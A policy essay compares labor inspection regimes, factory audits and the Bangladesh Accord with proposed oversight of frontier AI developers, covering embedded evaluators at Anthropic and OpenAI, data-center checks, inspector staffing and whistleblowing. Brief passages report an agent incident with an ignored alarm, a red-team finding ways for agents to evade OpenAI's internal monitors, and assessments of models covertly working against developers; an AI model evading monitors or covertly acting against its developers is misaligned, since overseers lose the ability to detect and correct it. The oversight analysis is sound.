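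A resident inspector at OpenAI would have had about six weeks between the first sightings in late May and the attack in July. The inspector could have questioned the team that saw the agent use the message board, then read the 27 June alarm and asked why the test was still running. But the inspector might also have agreed with the on-call staff, who had the same facts and saw no need to stop the test.

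In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had been working at the plant while the hole formed. Inspectors who see the same place every day can stop noticing what is odd about it, and may come to like the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident may stay at one plant and also sends in visiting specialists.

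An AI inspectorate could easily combine resident inspectors with visiting teams. Three residents at each of a dozen developers would come to 36 people, which is tiny for a labor inspectorate, though they would be expensive to employ. Visiting teams could arrive unannounced several times a year to check what the residents had grown used to. A country that can't afford residents would do better to insist on good records than to send more visitors, because a visitor sees a fast-moving company only on the day of the visit.

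### Inspecting the data center

The data center is the part of an AI company that looks most like a factory. Scher observes that chips and data centers are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint. An inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers, check who rents them and look at the electricity meter.

These checks would reveal large training runs. Suppose a developer trains a model at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 50,000 chips, each doing a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Together they do 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, so the run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 70 megawatts throughout the run. A company cannot hide that from its electricity supplier. If its register had no model from those two months, the inspector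 would have good reason to ask what the chips had been used for.

The company might answer that it was serving customers, and the meter could not show whether that was true. As Ansari explains, power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its work. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

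For now, a data center visit mainly lets inspectors check the company's registers against what is physically there. They can confirm that the chips in the records exist, and they may find a training run that the company left out of them. They learn little about whether the company tested the model properly or who can copy the weights, because that information is in the records and with the engineers.

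Inspectors also have to know that a data center exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the inspected state may not refuse. No state has ever used this power. An equivalent for AI would help against a large secret data center, whose heat and electricity use might reveal it, but not against small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than a single server with eight H100 chips provides.

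## Can invited evaluators replace state inspectors?

The largest AI developers have begun to let private evaluators work inside their companies, but they choose whom to admit and on what terms. Clothing brands have relied on private inspectors since the 1990s, and their experience suggests how such arrangements can fail.

### Clean audits and deadly factories

In the 1990s, journalists and unions exposed child labor and other abuses at factories that supplied Nike, Gap and other brands. The brands responded by writing codes of conduct and hiring auditing firms to check whether suppliers followed them. A typical "social audit" takes a day or two. The auditors walk through the factory, read the wage and time records, interview some workers and write a report for the brand. Sometimes the brand pays, but often the factory does, because it can show one certificate to many buyers. The auditors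 cannot fine anyone or stop work. The brand can cancel its orders, but then it has to find another supplier.

In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard that covers safety, pay and hours. RINA had relied on a Pakistani subcontractor for the checks. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. Auditors could not have foreseen the arson, but locked exits are among the easiest hazards to find.

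On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. The owner had added floors without proper permission. Cracks appeared the day before, and an engineer called the building unsafe. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but the garment factories ordered their workers back in. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland and Bureau Veritas, two large European firms, had visited factories there in the previous two years. Their clients had hired them to check working conditions, not the structure. Survivors and relatives sued Bureau Veritas and the Canadian retailer Loblaw, but the Ontario courts dismissed the case.

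State inspectors did no better than private auditors at Rana Plaza. Bangladesh had ratified Convention No. 81 in 1972 but had very few inspectors. The collapse therefore does not prove that public inspection beats private auditing, but it does show that a clean audit is weak evidence about anything the client did not pay the auditor to check. Similarly, an evaluator hired to test whether an AI model can help make weapons could report good results without ever looking at the company's monitoring.

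### What makes auditors lenient

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if they had audited the factory before, or if the team had less training or experience. The study adjusted for differences between factories but could not observe the true number of violations, so some of the gap between factory-paid and buyer-paid audits may come from differences in the factories themselves.

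*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one mattered.

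The evidence on announcing audits in advance is mixed. Kuruvilla (2021), in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, found that about 45% of some 40,000 audits rested on false or unreliable information. Factories that know the date can prepare a second set of time sheets and coach their workers. But Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) found that factories improved more when highly trained auditors announced their visits. Managers may cooperate better with auditors who do not try to catch them out, or they may just tidy up before each visit. It is hard to tell from audit data which explanation is right.

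### The Bangladesh Accord

After the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. The brands paid into a common fund in proportion to their orders, up to $500,000 a year each. Brands and unions held equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, which had a chair from the ILO. The Accord hired its own engineers, who reported more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,106 factories, and it published their reports with the factories' names.

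The brands had promised to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and to make sure factories could afford the repairs. If a brand broke its promises, unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. By that year factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

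Brands still paid for these inspections, but no single brand chose the inspector, edited the report or could leave whenever it liked. The Accord covered neither wages nor factories that made clothes only for other buyers, and it could operate only as long as the state allowed it. A Bangladeshi court ordered its office to close, and in 2020 a local council that includes factory owners took over its work.

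An equivalent for AI would need buyers to take the role of the brands. Banks, hospitals and governments buy a great deal of AI, and they could refuse to buy from a developer that shut evaluators out. The system would also need an organization like the unions, with the right to enforce the developers' promises.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators at his company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" so that it could verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and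 Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke in favor of embedding evaluators.

Bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot send them home. Amodei's evaluators would be guests, so their independence would depend on the terms of the invitation. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

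- Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. Developers may redact only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
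- Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and talk to staff one-on-one.

Some signatories run organizations that would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in the matter. Still, their demands address most of what went wrong with factory audits and resemble Convention No. 81's rules on private interviews and conflicts of interest. The demands include no right to arrive uninvited and no power to order a repair, and the signatories described embedding as a complement to other oversight.

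### Anthropic's evaluators

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that it would work with Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). It acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but argues that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

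Accenture also sells AI services to other companies, and in December 2025 it had announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to its clients. This seems to conflict with the letter's demand that evaluators do no other significant business with the developer. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in a model might lose colleagues a sale.

METR, by contrast, lives mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers, according to its own profile. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received desks, company equipment and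 roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

### The redacted evidence

METR was already working inside Anthropic when the company made this announcement. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build its successors, new risks may arrive faster than outsiders can check for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI.

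METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

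Anthropic's reason is serious because a rival that learned how a developer had sped up its research could copy the method, which people worried about the pace of AI would especially want to avoid. But almost any good evidence of how fast a company is moving would also interest its rivals, so the same reason could justify hiding nearly all of it. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and thought the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

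Labor inspectors also keep company secrets from the public, but their evidence goes to a public authority, which can act on it without publishing it. No American law obliges METR or Anthropic to give the redacted evidence to a regulator, and the people who have seen it can only advise.

METR's access was still useful. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was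 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The managers at Upper Big Branch also kept one account for inspectors and another for themselves. Anthropic's two versions differed much less, and Anthropic itself handed over the private one. But someone who read only the public report would have been too confident that the threshold was some way off.

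### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a research lab). According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

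Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence on whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

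Apollo also may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. Under such a rule, an inspector at Fazenda Brasil Verde would have needed the ranch's confirmation before reporting what the workers said about their wages, unless other evidence supported their account. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping an employee's misunderstanding from being published as fact, but the rule does the most harm where interviews are the only evidence.

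METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, and it also intends to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argues they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

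### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Microsoft, whose chief executive had supported embedded evaluators, did not sign.

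The accord at first set no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. They are also to publish a timeline for technical safety controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the January date as well (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

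A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that has never tested a frontier model. The AI accord's main value may be that outsiders can now ask each company who its auditor is. The table compares these arrangements with the Bangladesh Accord and a labor inspector's visit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who can redact | Who can end it |
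|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor inspector, Convention No. 81 | The state | The state | Workplaces, required records, staff | The state, to protect secrets | Nobody, while the law stands |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions | Brands, through a common fund | Fire, electrical and structural safety | No single brand | No single brand, during the contract |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies model use | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Anthropic, within agreed categories | Either side |
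| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Mainly the two companies | Access comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard | Either side |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no company money; OpenAI supplies Apollo's computing | Selected models, code and records | OpenAI, for confidential information | Short, fixed assessments that OpenAI need not renew |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not set | Not set | Each company, without penalty |

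### Levels of assurance, and a legal duty

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, and colleagues published a more ambitious plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions. The plan uses AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

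At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of existing practice and a sensible minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors also see more internal records, interview staff and look more closely at the organization. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, auditors would check more continuously and take less on trust. At level 4, the result should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which rival states would need before relying on an audit under a treaty.

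METR's weeks at Anthropic seem closest to level 2, since the team had internal data and interviewed staff. Most of the labor inspector's advantages come at the higher levels, because inspectors arrive assuming that an employer may be lying. The scale would let a reader distinguish a week of model tests from a year inside the company, though both may appear in a press release as an "independent audit".

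Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but auditors passed most of the plants that exceeded the particle limit. Illinois could avoid the same result by having a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers finance. The scheme would cover only a few companies, so it would be cheap to run, and a second team could repeat a sample of each audit. But good auditors are scarce, and some would be assigned to developers they had previously worked for.

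### The case for private evaluators

METR lists about 25 technical staff, several of them well known for their research on AI risk. A new ministry bound by civil service pay scales would probably take years to hire a similar group. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes.

Private evaluators can also start sooner. METR had a team inside Anthropic in August, before any of the pledges. In December, European officials were still exchanging letters with OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer.

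Companies may also show more to people who cannot fine them. METR and Apollo can ask engineers for help with an experiment, and the engineers have little reason to call a lawyer first. A minister who dislikes METR's findings also cannot transfer its staff or cut its main funding. This independence is an advantage in the United States, where the federal government prefers cooperation to regulation and may not create an inspectorate soon. But private evaluators depend on donors, who can lose interest or have views of their own.

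### The case against

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. A state inspectorate that hired from the same small circle would also have this problem, though the law could impose waiting periods.

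An evaluator also cannot make a company do anything. When METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, it could only publish its opinion. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in the spring, METR expected the company to update the public version, according to METR (2026). Such persuasion works with a company that cares about the evaluator's opinion, but a developer that cared less could ignore the criticism or not renew the invitation.

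Invited evaluators may soften their reports because they need developers to let them in. METR isn't funded by the companies, which protects it from the pressure that Gujarat's auditors gave way to, but a harsh report about one developer could make that developer and others reluctant to give it access. Factory auditors had a similar reason to be lenient, even when nobody asked them to be.

Relying on invitations also leaves out the companies that most need checking. None of the arrangements in the table covers a Chinese developer, and Microsoft has only called in general terms for embedding evaluators. Factories with locked exits could lose orders if they refused an audit, but an AI developer loses very little by refusing evaluators. Only a legal duty, or customers acting together as the brands did in Bangladesh, would reach developers that don't volunteer.

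### What an invitation makes possible

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and they found that the monitors did not cover some training runs. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

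A labor inspector can establish that a required monitor was off on a given day, but could not easily find out whether a working monitor can be fooled. Somebody has to attack the monitor with help from the people who built it, and a hostile company could make such a test nearly impossible.

Inspectors also mostly check whether a company has followed a rule, and there is no rule about how fast AI may accelerate research. METR could study this acceleration because Anthropic agreed to it, and could change its methods as the data came in. The ILO wants inspectors to report abuses that existing law does not cover, but inspectors seldom have eleven weeks at one company to look for them.

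Some of this cooperation would probably disappear if every evaluator reported to a prosecutor. A state inspectorate could still hire people from METR or Apollo for particular visits, as Brazil's labor auditors may call in outside specialists. The company could not redact what they told the inspectorate. Other evaluators could keep their invitations, and engineers could still discuss half-formed worries with them without making a formal statement.

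## How do a few inspectors decide where to look?

A right of entry does not help workplaces that inspectors never visit. Convention No. 81 requires each state to have enough inspectors to do the job effectively, but it does not set a number. Most inspectorates visit only a small share of workplaces in any year, so it matters a lot which ones they choose. An AI inspectorate would have very few companies to visit, but each would hold far more records than the inspectors could read.

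### How many inspectors a country needs

To fill the gap in the treaty, the ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) suggests rough benchmarks of one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrializing economies, 20,000 in economies in transition and 40,000 in the least developed countries. ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, noted that many countries were still far from these ratios. The ILO says that "sufficient" has no official definition, and that it uses the ratio because it has no other figure it can compare across countries. The ratio doesn't account for the number of workplaces or the distance between them.

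The United States falls well short. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, counted about 1,800 federal and state safety inspectors in its 2025 *Death on the Job* report, or one for roughly every 85,000 workers. It calculated that the federal inspectors would need 185 years to visit every workplace in their charge once. The comparison with Brazil is slightly unfair because Brazil's labor auditors also enforce wage law, which a separate agency does in the United States. But that agency had fewer than 700 investigators in 2025, and including them still leaves about 60,000 workers per inspector.

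Brazil had 2,837 active labor auditors in 2003 and just over 1,800 in 2025, according to Senator Mecias de Jesus's *Emenda ao PL 1466/2025*, a proposal to create 2,500 more posts. The 2025 count was the lowest in 35 years and about half the 3,644 posts the law provides for. Pateo and Lobo (2025), in *Crescimento sem formalização do trabalho*, a note from the government research institute Ipea, trace most of the fall to the years after 2013, when the government stopped holding recruitment exams and auditors kept retiring.

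A new exam in 2024 provided for 900 new auditors. By May 2026 auditors filled 2,680 posts, according to *Of. n. 194/2026-CD/GDASB* (Santana, 2026), a letter from a member of Congress to the minister who controls federal hiring. Nearly 300 auditors could already retire. In August, *Paim pede ampliação do número de auditores fiscais do trabalho* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reported Senator Paulo Paim's figure of about 2,600 auditors for more than 103 million workers. That is almost 40,000 workers per auditor, the ILO's ratio for the least developed countries.

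Brazil has one auditor for about every 24,000 of its 64 million employees, a count that excludes the self-employed. Much of the disagreement over how many auditors Brazil needs comes from which workers are counted. Pateo and Lobo count employees and estimate 4,248 or 6,372 auditors, depending on whether Brazil is classed as industrializing or industrial. De Jesus counts the whole labor force, assumes one inspector per 20,000 people, and estimates about 5,500.

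Regional staffing also differs widely from the national average. In March 2025, Amazonas, a state three times the size of Spain, had 18 auditors for 1.9 million workers. Pará, where the Fazenda Brasil Verde ranch is, had 51 auditors, with an average age of 57, for 4.2 million workers. The Federal District had 131 for 1.8 million, but de Jesus notes that this includes ministry managers who do not do inspections.

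### One visit in 35 years

The labor ministry reports its inspection figures to the ILO every year, as Convention No. 81 requires. The Ministério do Trabalho e Emprego's *Relatório anual sobre os trabalhos da Secretaria de Inspeção do Trabalho* for 2023 counts 5,923,238 establishments liable to inspection and 169,372 that auditors inspected. The yearly chance of a visit was therefore

169,372 ÷ 5,923,238 ≈ 2.9%

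and at that rate auditors would take about 35 years to get round every establishment once.

The auditors' union, Sinait, has published Santana's letter, which uses the same figures to argue for more hiring but misdates them to 2024. The union wants more staff, so it has a reason to make the shortage look bad, but these figures come from the ministry's own report.

Thirty-five years is an average, and auditors do not choose workplaces at random. The ministry estimates that inspections in 2023 affected 35.8 million workers, a large share of Brazil's employees. "Affected" is loosely defined, but the total is plausible because 3,973 of the inspected establishments had more than 1,000 workers. About a third of all inspected establishments had five or fewer. Auditors probably visit a large meatpacking plant far more often than every 35 years and may never visit a corner shop.

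The chance that an inspector will visit has fallen steeply. Pateo and Lobo estimate that an establishment with employees had an 11.3% chance of a visit each year in the 2000s and has a 3.8% chance now. The earlier figure is conservative because it assumes that auditors then worked at today's slower pace. The visits that auditors recorded between 1999 and 2007 give about 13%. De Jesus cites different counts of establishments, which would put the fall at roughly 10% to 4%.

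Pateo and Lobo suggest that weak enforcement helps explain a puzzle in the Brazilian economy. In the 2000s, registered jobs grew as a share of all private employment when unemployment fell. Since 2022 unemployment has fallen again, but unregistered jobs have grown just as fast as registered ones. Pateo and Lobo have not yet tested this hypothesis against other explanations.

Brazil has plenty of candidates. Auditors start at about R$22,900 a month, roughly ten times what the average unregistered employee earns, and 2,700 people passed the exam for the 900 posts. The labor ministry asked to hire the other 1,800 too. In July, *Governo sinaliza que não vai convocar cadastro reserva de auditores do trabalho* (Gullino, 2026) reported that the government was likely to refuse. Auditors and candidates were still pressing for the hiring on 5 December, according to *Auditores do trabalho cobram convocação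 de aprovados para recomposição de quadro* (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

Pateo and Lobo argue that cost is a poor excuse for not hiring more auditors. They estimate that 900 new auditors would cost about R$280 million a year and bring in R$431 million, almost all of it in fines. This assumes that each recruit would collect as much as a current auditor. Brazil's fiscal rules also limit the growth of total spending, so the new posts would count against that limit even if they paid for themselves.

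### Choosing the most dangerous workplaces

An inspectorate that cannot hire more inspectors can still make better choices about where to send them. In their OSHA lottery study, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) also examined how much OSHA lost by picking the wrong workplaces. They trained machine-learning models on past records to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They then simulated different ways of allocating the same number of inspections.

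OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the models predicted a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth more than $1 billion to society over the decade studied.

Part of the problem was that OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate. Suppose a plant with 100 workers has 10 injuries a year and a plant with 1,000 workers has 60. The small plant has the higher rate, 10 per 100 workers compared with 6. But if an inspection cuts injuries by 9% at either plant, it prevents about one injury a year at the small plant and about five at the large one. An inspector who wants to prevent the most injuries should go to the large plant first.

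These gains come from a simulation and would probably shrink in practice. The predictions rely on injury counts reported by employers, who would have more reason to hide injuries if they knew that a high count brings an inspector. The data also leave out businesses that the state doesn't know about, so no model trained on official records would have led inspectors to a clandestine sewing shop. Workers in small companies would hardly ever see an inspector either, however badly their employers treated them.

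An inspectorate should keep some of its visits random, because random visits leave every employer with some risk of inspection and provide the data needed to test the predictions. Johnson, Levine and Toffel could do their study only because OSHA had once used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect.

Their method would not help choose among AI developers, because there are only about a dozen and none has a long record of countable injuries. The point about size does carry over, because a failure in the strongest model, or in one that hundreds of millions of people use, could do much more damage than a failure at a small developer, even if the small developer has sloppier procedures.

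### Staffing an AI inspectorate

The hardest problem for labor inspectorates is visiting enough workplaces. This would be easy to solve for AI, because there are few enough frontier developers that inspectors could visit each one every month. The difficulty would be finding inspectors who understand what they see there.

Existing AI bodies are small, and none was set up to inspect premises. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has around 200 staff, while the companies it deals with have tens of thousands of researchers between them. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 people that year, but they included lawyers, policy specialists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI in Europe.

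The calculation below shows what an inspectorate for a dozen developers might need. Its assumptions are illustrative, but moderately changing any one of them does not alter the scale of the result.

| Task | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 12 developers × 3 | 36 |
| Visiting teams | 12 developers × 4 visits × 6 people × 4 weeks, at 40 working weeks a year | 29 |
| Handling complaints and incident reports | A small desk that someone staffs at all hours | 10 |
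| Law, security, computing and management | Assumed | 25 |
| Total | | 100 |

If the 75 people in the first three rows each cost $500,000 a year and the other 25 each cost $200,000, salaries would come to $42.5 million. Computing would add $19 million if each of the 48 visits needed as much as METR's team used to read transcripts at OpenAI, about $400,000. The total is about $62 million a year, roughly a tenth of OSHA's budget. Rich countries could easily afford it, and so could the developers if the law made them pay a fee.

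Hiring the 75 specialists is the hard part, because that is about three times METR's technical staff. The US government's general pay scale stops just under $200,000, while experienced researchers at the leading developers often earn several times that, including shares. So the inspectorate can hire enough of them only if the legislature exempts it from normal pay rules, as the United States has done for several financial regulators.

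Recruits also give up more than money. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to direct the US center. The White House pushed him out after four days, according to The Next Web. Other researchers will remember that when a government offers them a job. Brazil protects its auditors with permanent posts, and an AI inspectorate that could not match private salaries would have even more reason to offer secure jobs.

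AI models can already read transcripts, match registers and spot gaps much faster than a person, which may allow smaller visiting teams. An inspectorate would still need enough human experts to check the models' conclusions.

The United States, the EU and Britain would also compete for the same specialists. Three separate inspectorates of this size would need 225 of them. The inspectorates could manage with many fewer by accepting each other's findings, but only if secrecy laws allowed them to share evidence.

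### Where to look inside a company

With a dozen companies to oversee, inspectors must choose which records to read instead of which sites to visit. Nobody can read all of a large developer's records, so inspectors would have to take samples.

Suppose a developer fails to monitor a share *f* of its training runs, and an inspector checks *n* runs at random. The chance of finding at least one unmonitored run is

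1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the company leaves out 5% of its runs, an inspector needs to check only 59 runs at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If it leaves out one run in a thousand, the inspector needs to check about 3,000. Random checks are therefore good at finding habits but can easily miss a single event, and a single badly handled run may cause the damage.

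Inspectors could start with the records most likely to matter, such as alarms that staff closed without acting, anything involving the newest models, and tests that run without monitors, as OpenAI's hacking tests did. Companies would gradually learn this pattern, as the Chilean fish sellers did, so part of the sample should stay random. To find a single hidden event, though, an inspector usually needs someone to tell them where it is.

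### Hiding the complaint

Labor inspectorates get much of their information about where to look from workers. Article 15(c) of Convention No. 81 requires inspectors to treat the source of a complaint as "absolutely confidential" and not to let the employer know that a complaint led to the visit. The second requirement helps keep the source confidential, because an employer who knows that somebody complained can often guess who it was.

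Scarce inspections undermine both duties. If routine visits come every 35 years on average, the chance of one in any given month is about 0.24%. Suppose a worker has just argued with the owner about unpaid overtime, and there is a 5% chance that the worker complains and brings an inspector within the month. Let *c* be the chance of a complaint visit and *r* the chance of a routine one. If an inspector does turn up, the probability that a complaint lies behind it is

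*c* ÷ [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)]

With these numbers it comes to about 96%. The inspector can keep perfectly quiet and the owner will still draw the right conclusion.

An AI developer that received four routine visits a year on random dates would have roughly a one-in-three chance of a visit in any month. With the same 5% monthly risk of a complaint, complaints would then account for only about 14% of visits. Frequent routine visits thus protect informants, because a visit is weak evidence that someone complained. With only a dozen companies to cover, an inspectorate could visit that often.

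The inspector's questions could still reveal the informant. If only six people know about a failed test, an inspector who asks for that test by name narrows the company's search to those six. Inspectors could avoid this by demanding the same registers at every visit, interviewing many employees each time, and reaching the suspicious entry as if by chance. Sometimes they would have to wait a few weeks, which might be too long if the danger was immediate.

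Complaints are an uneven guide to violations even where informants are safe. *Why Complain?* (Weil and Pyles, 2005) compared complaints made to the US wage agency with survey data on underpayment. More than a hundred workers lost overtime pay for every complaint the agency received, and the industries with the most complaints were often not those with the most violations. Workers who don't know the law stay silent, and so do those who fear for their jobs, like the miners at Upper Big Branch.

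### Engineers in place of workers

The people at risk from an AI model are mostly outside the company, so an inspectorate would depend on the developer's own staff for complaints. Staff who speak up risk losing shares that may be worth millions, and they may struggle to find similar work because only a dozen or so companies do it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators, and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

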